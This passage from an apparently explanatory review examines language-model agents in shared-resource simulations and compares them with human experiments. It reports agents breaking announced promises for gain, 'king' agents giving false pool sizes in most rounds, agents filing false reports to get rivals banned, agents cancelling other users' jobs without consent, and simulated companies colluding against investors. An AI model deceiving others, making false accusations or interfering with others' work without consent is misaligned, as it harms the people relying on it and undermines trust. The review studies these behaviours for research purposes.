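Interaction between agents can magnify such differences. Changing the persona from plain to descriptive altered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents, and by 75 points when two copies played each other. An agent that defects slightly more often may lead its partner to defect too, so a small change can grow over ten rounds. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but the effect on DeepSeek was smaller when two copies played each other than against the scripted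 opponents.

This was not a commons game, but fishers in GovSim also see what the others took last month, and a similar process could occur there. A wording test with a single agent, like the one in the token game, may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same wording would affect a group.

Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which features of a simulation are relevant to their claim, vary both the relevant and irrelevant ones, and limit the claim to the conditions in which it holds. The distinction is useful because agents can reasonably respond to some changes. A suggested catch may tell an agent what the other fishers are likely to take, which a sensible agent could use, but rewriting the same description as a table gives it no comparable reason to change its catch.

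A result from one prompt supports a claim only about that model with that prompt. For example, the GovSim results show that GPT-4-turbo's agents could sustain the fishery as the researchers described it, but not that the model generally conserves shared resources, and the pasture results suggest that it did not. To support a claim about the model in general, researchers would need to try several wordings, stories and formats and report the full range of results. If the model overused the resource in nearly all of these versions, the evidence for a general tendency would be much stronger.

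Comparisons that keep the prompt fixed are more reliable. For instance, Gemini's agents preserved more of the shared energy reserve at a higher reasoning effort, and because the prompt was the same at both settings, its wording alone could not have caused the difference. With another prompt, though, the improvement might have been larger, smaller or absent.

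## Promises, unequal power and penalties

A group's rules can change how much its agents take by giving them a reason to choose differently or by removing an option. If nobody may take more than $30, an agent that takes $30 may have shown no restraint. An agent's choice is evidence of its disposition only if the choice was free, so for each experiment below we need to know whether the agents could have taken more.

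### Breaking a promise about a catch

Agents in GovSim make promises in free conversation, so each group promises something different. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, made promises comparable by writing them in advance. In their fishing game, three fishers each choose once how many fish to catch, from 0 to 5. If the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, each keeps their catch. The researchers told a model what it and the other two fishers had publicly announced, then asked how many fish it would actually catch.

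Breaking a promise in this game can have very different effects, assuming that the others keep theirs:

| Model's promise | Others' promises, in total | Model's catch | Effect of breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | The model gains 4 fish and nobody loses any |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | The lake survives and everyone gains |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | The lake survives, but the model gets nothing |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | The lake collapses and everyone loses |

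None of these is selfish in the sense of gaining at the group's expense, because the researchers count the group as worse off only if the lake collapses, and then the promise-breaker gets nothing either. Yet their results list a few broken promises in groups of four as selfish, which the published rules do not allow.

They tested nine models. The table shows how often four of them broke a promise in groups of three, as a percentage of all decisions, with the average for all nine.

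| Model | Any broken promise | Model gains, group no worse off | Generous | Neither gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 65% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 58% | 4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 64% | 11% | 4% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 17% | 4% | 30% |
| Average of nine models | 68% | 39% | 4% | 25% |

A model that ignored its own promise and always took the most profitable catch would break five promises out of six, or 83%, which is GPT-5's rate. The last column is harder to interpret because the breaks that Shi, Zhang and colleagues call "sabotaging" also include excessive caution. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had promised to catch 2 fish, which would have brought the total to exactly 9. It caught none, explaining that the others might take more than they had said. The column also seems to include changes that made no difference because the lake would have collapsed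 anyway.

Selfish breaks were common in a public goods game, where each player has 5 tokens and the group shares 1.5 times what its members contribute. With three players, keeping a promised token earns the player a net 0.5 and costs each of the others 0.5. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B made selfish breaks in 83% of decisions, the same rate a player who never contributes would have. The rate was 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and zero for Qwen3-30B.

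Across all six games in the study, models broke 57% of promises. They broke promises 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38% when the gain came at the group's expense. They made generous breaks in 28% of the cases where one was possible.

No rule forced the models to keep or break a promise, but the prompt told them to maximise their payout, and they had not made the promises themselves. The results show that a line saying "you publicly announced" a particular catch often has little effect when a model is given such an instruction. They are weaker evidence of whether a model would keep an agreement it had negotiated.

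Keeping a promise is not clear evidence of honesty either. In half of all three-fisher decisions, Qwen3-30B also kept its word even though breaking it would have earned more without harming the group. It may have been repeating the number in the prompt, as some models did with the pre-filled amounts in the token game.

### One agent that can take the rest

In most of the simulations so far, all agents had the same rights to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent more power, a design based on a laboratory experiment with people. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, without talking to each other. The pool doubles after each round, as in GovSim, up to a maximum of $120, and collapses if less than $12 remains.

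In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and each may take up to $30. In the unequal versions, three agents choose first, and the fourth sees their choices before taking its own share. A "boss" is still limited to $30, while a "king" may take everything that is left. If an agent takes z dollars and R dollars remain after everyone has chosen, the agent earns

z/3 + R/4

for that round. Taking another $3 therefore earns an agent $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by $0.75, a net gain of 25 cents. Each of the others loses 75 cents.

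The king has surprisingly little to gain from its power before the last round. Suppose the three "peasants" take $12 each and leave $84:

| King takes | King earns this round | Pool next round |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $21 | $120 |
| $24 | $23 | $120 |
| $84 | $28 | $0 |

A king that takes everything earns $5 more that round than one that takes $24, but gives up all later income. If the peasants keep to $12, even a purely selfish king should wait until the last round to take everything, unless its discount factor is below about 0.18. Taking everything earlier is therefore better evidence of short-sightedness than of selfishness.

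The results for six of the study's eleven models show how much the extra power mattered. Each model played five runs of each version.

| Model | Full runs, equal agents | Full runs, boss | Full runs, king | King's average share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 30% |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% |
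| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 96% |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 90% |

Across all eleven models, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds was 34.5% lower in groups with a boss and 72.7% lower in groups with a king than in equal groups.

GPT-4o-mini's behaviour changed most. As an equal, it never took more than its share of the sustainable amount, but as king it took nearly everything in the first round. It could identify the better strategy, since all six models correctly answered at least 92% of separate questions about whether grabbing or conserving yields more over several rounds. The literary associations of "king" do not seem to explain this behaviour, because the result was the same when the prompt called the agents A and D.

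The peasants often overused the pool too, taking more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 64% of their decisions with GPT-5, 68% with o3 and 100% with o4-mini. Some of GPT-5's written reasoning described cooperation as futile when the king could take everything, so some of these collapses may be failures of coordination.

The king played by GPT-4o voluntarily held back for most of the run, the clearest case of restraint in these games. It typically took about $15 to $20 a round until round 11, then about $75 in round 12. In the last round, it reasoned that it no longer needed to consider sustainability, and the peasants reasoned similarly. We would expect this pattern from a patient agent that gives little weight to the others' earnings.

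GPT-5's groups survived with a boss for a different reason. There was a limit on what the boss could take, and the workers showed restraint. The boss took about $30 in every round, the most it was allowed, so its behaviour is no evidence of restraint. The workers took about $9 each, which brought the total to $57, just within what the pool could replace. Without the limit, GPT-5's groups lasted fewer than four rounds on average.

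In another version, the king announced the size of the pool before the peasants chose. The kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The models came up with these falsehoods themselves, unlike the promises in the fishing game. Most models understated the size of the pool. A low figure can lead peasants to take less, which leaves more for the king but can also protect the pool. The groups did not collapse detectably sooner than with an ordinary king, but the king's average share of what was left rose from 56% to about 65%.

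### Reporting and banning

The villagers in Gupta and colleagues' simulation could fine one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), agents can instead report one another, and a reported agent may permanently lose the right to fish. Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish for 15 rounds, and each may catch up to 100 fish a round. They can see each other's catches and send messages. Their instructions are to maximise their reward while the fishery survives and to follow guidelines that require sustainable fishing.

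The researchers made half the agents bad actors. Some were models trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to fishing. Others had a prompt telling them to win no matter what.

At first, any report led to an immediate ban. The agents trained on bad data broke the fishing guidelines more often than the good agents, but most of their reports were accurate. In two other settings, a social media market and a contest between chatbots, they filed many false reports against competitors. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that agents benefit from reporting overfishing because overfishing damages the lake they depend on. But banning a careful fisher would also leave more fish for the rest, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why the reports were accurate. Overfishing may have been easier to identify because every catch was public.

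The agents told to win at all costs made far more false reports in the fishery, even though their prompt did not mention reporting. So many agents were banned that fishing ended within three rounds, before the fish could run out.

The researchers then tried four other ways of handling reports. They scored each by how well it removed agents that had broken the guidelines while keeping those that had not. A score of 1 means the method did no better than banning agents at random.

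| What happens after a report | Bad actors trained on bad data | Bad actors told to win at all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Ban if a small language model confirms the report | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Same check, but an unconfirmed report gets the reporter banned | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| Same check, with reports weighted by the reporter's record | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Same weighting, with growing penalties for false reports | 4.47 | 1.91 |

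In the last system, an agent's reliability score after v confirmed and f rejected reports is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. One false report lowers the score to 1/3, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to return to 2/3. After two false reports, it needs 18. An agent that keeps mixing true and false reports at a steady rate therefore eventually loses its influence. This system ranked in the top two in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

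These scores measure whom the group bans, and the comparison does not include a lake without reporting, so we can't tell whether the threat of a ban made anyone fish less. Even if the lake did last longer with reporting, the reason could be that bans left fewer agents fishing. Under the published rules, 20 agents who always took the maximum would empty the lake in the second fishing round. If only four remained and still took the maximum, it would last until the 13th.

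An agent that fished less to avoid a ban would be choosing under threat. To find out whether it cared about the lake or the other fishers, researchers could remove the penalty partway through and see whether it kept fishing less.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

A group could also hand all the decisions to a single agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams of separate agents, one per user. The resources did not grow back. In one setting, researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI services charge for. In a typical case, four users shared a budget of 100 million tokens but had jobs that needed 288 million. In the other settings, users shared machines for testing software before a deadline, a fully booked clinic calendar, or a group order or booking.

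The table compares coordinators with teams whose agents could communicate. The first two rows give the value of completed work as a share of the maximum possible value. The third gives the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who made way.

| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, team |
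|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Testing machines | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator met one user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

This comparison resembles the single-user test proposed in the first section. With the token budget, Opus 5 lost 36% of the possible value even with no rivals, so competition between agents can't explain that part of the loss. Dividing the users among separate agents raised the loss by another 34 percentage points. But the coordinator could also see every user's request, so the extra loss may come from missing information as well as from conflicting goals.

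Much of the teams' trouble came from agents doing too little rather than rushing to grab the resource. When the number of users sharing the token budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also spent tokens on jobs they did not finish. Adding a leader agent improved the results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. This suggests that the agents were willing to follow a plan but had not made one themselves.

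The token budget also tests restraint, because the system let agents cancel or shrink other users' jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. This restraint did not necessarily help the group, since runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same case without it.

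In the group orders, a message about the user's request was nearly always sent before an agent completed the order, but it often hadn't reached that agent's prompt. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's teams then met the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the rule. The rule gave the agents information and kept them from acting too early, so the improvement doesn't mean they became more considerate.

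Agents can coordinate badly even when their goals don't conflict. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the problem in a simpler setting. Nine identical agents each choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Service A can complete six jobs and service B two, so the group can complete at most eight. When the agents all saw a record of a recent success at A, those running on a Haiku model all chose A in each of 24 runs, completing six jobs and leaving B idle. If each had chosen A at random with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

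## Do the agents behave like people?

Researchers often simulate farmers and fishers to learn about real ones. For that purpose, the agents should make the choices that people would make in the same position, good or bad. Since the late 1980s, experimenters have studied how people use common-pool resources, and they know a good deal about it, but people and language models have rarely played exactly the same game.

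### What people do with a shared resource

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, questioned a common assumption in political theory, that people who are strongly tempted to break a commitment will keep it only if an outside authority enforces it. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, summarises this line of experiments. Each of eight players receives 10 or 25 tokens a round and divides them between a shared resource and an activity with a fixed return. The more tokens the group puts into the resource, the less each one earns there. Ostrom's figures imply that if the group puts in X tokens, its net gain over using them elsewhere is proportional to

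X(72 − X).

The group's net gain is largest when the players put in 36 tokens in total. In the Nash equilibrium, each player puts in 8, for a total of 64, and the group gets only about 39% of that maximum gain.

Players who could not talk averaged 34% when they had 10 tokens each and 21% when they had 25. A steady total of about 68 tokens would produce the 21% average, so people with 25 tokens overused the resource more than selfish players in equilibrium would. With 10 tokens, the equilibrium predicted the average outcome fairly well, but in many experiments no player followed the equilibrium strategy.

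Talking helped a great deal, although nobody enforced the agreements and players still chose anonymously. The table shows the results with 25 tokens each.

| What players could do | Share of the largest net gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every decision | 73% | – |
| Pay to fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
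| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

With 10 tokens each, groups that talked repeatedly reached 99%.

Like people, language-model agents overuse a shared resource more when they can't discuss it, as GovSim groups did when Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion. But agents may respond differently to information. In an experiment Ostrom describes, Moir told players which joint strategy would earn the group the most, and this affected how much they took only in the next round. In GovSim, one sentence stating the sustainable limit was enough to make several models preserve the fishery for a full year. The games may account for part of this difference, because a patient selfish fisher in GovSim has a reason to preserve the stock, while a selfish player in the game Ostrom describes gains by taking more than the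 group's best strategy allows. Giving the same sentence to people playing GovSim would be a fairer comparison.

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) had groups of five people collect tokens that grew back, worth 2 cents each. They did this in four-minute periods by moving figures around a grid of 841 cells. The grid started about a quarter full, with 210 tokens. A group could collect about 665 tokens by keeping the grid half full for most of the period and clearing it at the end.

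Groups that could neither chat nor punish exhausted the tokens in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. Groups that could chat beforehand often agreed to collect nothing for a set time, which let the sparse stock grow. Their earnings did not fall significantly when the experimenters later removed the chat. Allowing punishment without chat reduced earnings, whereas Gupta and colleagues' rule-based villagers needed punishment to keep cooperating.

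Researchers have also run such games in villages, because students are not fishers or farmers. EconPort's *A Crowding out Experiment in Rural Colombia* describes an experiment by Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis in which villagers decided how much time to spend gathering firewood, knowing that gathering it would damage the local water. Most had less than six years of schooling. In a related study, Cárdenas found that villagers in remote parts of Colombia reproduced the main results of the American laboratory experiments.

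### Why upstream players leave some water

Irrigation games, which Janssen, Anderies and Joshi studied in the laboratory, add unequal positions to the commons dilemma. Players contribute to the irrigation system, then take water in order from upstream to downstream. Anderies, Janssen and colleagues explain in *Environmental variability and collective action* that upstream players have little reason to share water when it is scarce, but downstream players have little reason to help maintain the system if they get no water.

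*Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons* compares laboratory games in Arizona with games in Thai and Colombian villages. Upstream villagers took more than an equal share of the water but left some for the others. In this they resembled a stationary bandit, who robs the same people every year and so has a reason to leave them enough to carry on. After a round with very unequal shares, the group contributed less in the next, which left less water for everyone and could make the shares still more unequal.

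In Shi and colleagues' simulated river, upstream households do not need anyone's labour, so even agents that behaved exactly like human farmers would lack this reason to take less water. The simulation may therefore differ from a real irrigation system because of its rules, however realistic its farmers are.

### Companies, investors and a warming climate

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) puts people and language models in the same game. It uses InvestESG, a simulation in which companies can spend part of their capital on slowing climate change. Each company pays for this alone, but all of them benefit from the lower risk of climate disasters. Spending also raises a company's public sustainability score, which may attract investors.

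Three companies and five investors played ten rounds, each representing a decade. Language models, either GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, made the decisions for both. The study compared them with:

- profit-driven agents that had learned by trial and error over 80,000 practice games
- a central planner, trained in the same way, that controlled all the companies' capital and aimed for the highest total profit
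- three people who played the companies in a single game

Both language models spent far more on the climate than the profit-driven agents did, and more than the planner. The study's term for this is over-cooperation, but spending above the planner's level reduces the group's total profit. A learning program found the planner's policy, so the policy may not be exactly optimal.

Two changes to the prompt reduced spending, though not to the planner's level. One added a table of costs and short-term benefits, which suggests that poor arithmetic caused part of the excess. The other removed all mention of the climate but kept the same payoffs, so part of the excess probably came from what the models had learned about climate change. The original prompt also cast each model as a company's "Chief Sustainability Officer", even though the model's stated goal was to maximise the company's long-term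 growth.

The three people also spent more than the benchmarks, and the study concludes that the language models resembled people more closely than the profit-driven agents did. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three players and one game. People and models may also have overspent for different reasons. The researchers could test this by giving people the same cost table and neutral wording, then checking whether their spending fell by a similar amount.

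The language-model companies spent much less on the climate once they could talk to each other. More than half of what they said in negotiations was about forming alliances, and one company proposed spending nothing in order to maximise profits. If all the companies cut their spending together, none of them looks worse to investors than its rivals. Talking helped the companies pursue their common interest, as it helped the players in Ostrom's experiments, but here the investors were not part of the agreement. The human players could not communicate, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have colluded too.

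The investors' instructions also mattered. In another version, ten investors received motives in the proportions found in a survey of more than 2,000 Vanguard customers, 48% of whom saw no reason to invest sustainably. Investors given that view chose companies with lower sustainability scores, as in the survey, but they were partly following their prompts. The companies responded by spending less, and those run by GPT-4.1 spent even less than the profit-driven agents. Whether a model seems more or less cooperative than the benchmarks can depend on its investors.

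### Learning from one round to the next

People often change their behaviour as they see what others do. In public goods games, they typically start by contributing about half of what they have, then give less each round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each player.

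Teo compared six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, with 96 people who had played the same game in St. Gallen. The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, or about 8 tokens over the game. The models' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on size. No combination of settings reproduced the human decline.

"Level-k" refers to how many steps of reasoning about others a player takes. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on. Teo argues that the models pick a level based on the general type of game and keep to it. For example, the largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But when the prompt identified the last round, this model nearly always contributed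 its usual amount, whereas people typically give somewhat less.

The argument that the models do not learn between rounds is less secure. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute on average, its own contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them. This is close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate on condition that others do. Suppose every player contributes

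a + 0.6 × the others' average in the last round.

Contributions then move towards a/0.4. If they start at 10 tokens, they fall towards 5 when a is 2 but rise towards 15 when a is 6. Players react to the previous round in the same way in both cases, so rising contributions do not prove that they ignore it. Teo reports the slope but not the value of a, which would help settle the question.

Newer models may also behave differently. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark stopped cooperating in the last round, and GPT-4o, playing the king, took far more in the final round of the shared-pool game. People's contributions usually drop only partly at the end, so models may imitate people poorly by planning either too far ahead or not far enough.

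According to Montero-Porras and colleagues' summary of the human version of the token game, a pre-filled amount changed how much people took at first, but the effect faded over repeated rounds after the experimenters removed it. The language models made only one decision each, so their results can't show whether the effect would fade for them too. To test this, researchers would need to have the models play the same number of rounds as people did, remove the pre-filled amount at the same point and show them the same results.

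### From plausible answers to group outcomes

Agents whose individual answers are reasonable can still produce the wrong result as a group. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the micro-to-macro validity gap. Errors in a model's output affect what the agents do, then spread or grow as the agents interact. The group's behaviour may look realistic even though the simulation gives little evidence about how a real group works.

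For example, suppose five people fish the GovSim lake, where the sustainable catch is 10 tonnes each per month. Two catch 12 tonnes, two catch 8 and one catches 10, so their errors cancel out and the lake recovers. Five copies of a model that each catch 11 tonnes are off by only 1 tonne each, but their errors add up and they empty the lake in the fourth month. The model would still look more accurate than the people on a questionnaire about intended catches.

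Making the agents more varied is harder than it sounds. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, adds noise around its usual choice. According to Teo, this does not reproduce the mixture of cooperators and free-riders found among people. Giving agents different backgrounds in their prompts may not last either, because Taillandier and colleagues warn that agents can drift back towards a model's default behaviour as they interact. They propose measuring this drift by

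1 − (variance of the agents' choices now) / (variance at the start).

The score is 0 if the agents differ as much as they did at first and 1 if they have all become the same. Real fishers who agree on a quota also become more alike, so a high score does not prove that the simulation is wrong. Researchers need to know how quickly comparable human groups converge.

Group results can also resemble those of people when individual behaviour does not fully match. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine open-weight models with people in a large networked Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. The selected model reproduced an early decline in cooperation and its later stabilisation, but it did not match people consistently at finer levels of behaviour. If individual agents respond differently from people, a new rule or payoff could make the group results diverge as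 well.

### Letting equations make the decision

To reduce these problems, Taillandier and colleagues propose giving the language model a smaller job. They describe a hypothetical simulation of farmers during a drought, which they have not run. Ordinary program code tracks the soil, the river, the farmers' debts and the legal limits on irrigation. The language model never chooses an amount of water. It only gives each farmer three scores between 0 and 1, based on the theory of planned behaviour from psychology:

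- attitude (A), which weighs the expected crop loss against the risk of a fine
- subjective norms (N), which reflect whether neighbours are obeying the restrictions
- perceived control (C), which is how able the farmer feels to carry out the plan

The program then calculates the farmer's intention to irrigate as

I = w₁A + w₂N + w₃C,

where the three weights add up to 1. It multiplies I by the amount of water the crop needs and reduces the result if it exceeds what the law, the pump or the water supply allows.

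Suppose the scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The intention is then 0.64, so a farmer whose crop needs 100 cubic metres requests 64. If the legal limit is 50, the farmer gets 50.

This makes the decision much easier to inspect. Researchers can compare the scores with surveys of farmers and the amounts with water-meter readings, and they can change one weight without rewriting the prompt. But the equations are assumptions too, and Taillandier and colleagues say that both the weights and the step from intention to water use need calibration. The formula also has no separate term for future seasons or for harm to farmers downstream. Unless the scores reflect these things, the formula itself will make the simulated farmers short-sighted and indifferent to their neighbours.

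Taillandier and colleagues also warn about "physics washing", in which an accurate model of a river makes untested assumptions about people seem equally reliable. To check whether the language model contributes anything, they suggest replacing it with a simple rule based on the same data. If the overall results stay the same, the language model has not helped explain them. Many outcomes in Shi and colleagues' river simulation might fail this test, because upstream households did well under several different decision rules.

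### What such simulations can still do

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* argues for replacing participants with language models in games about collective risks, because human experiments are expensive and it is hard to recruit enough people from different backgrounds. Simulations can also cover situations that no experimenter could stage, such as companies' decisions over a century of climate change. Marco Janssen, one of the paper's authors, also ran many of the human experiments described above.

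Researchers cannot check the agents directly where no human data exist. Taillandier and colleagues accept simulations for exploring assumptions and suggesting hypotheses, but not for making precise forecasts. Even for exploration, they want the main pattern to hold across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different models, and they want the work to end in a prediction that someone can test without the simulation. Their requirements are looser for training exercises and educational games, where a simulated character mainly needs to be plausible and engaging.

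The companies' collusion in the climate game could provide such a prediction. If the simulation is right, human players who compete for investors should spend less on the climate when they can negotiate with each other. Researchers could test this by running the game with many groups of people and letting half the groups talk before each decision.
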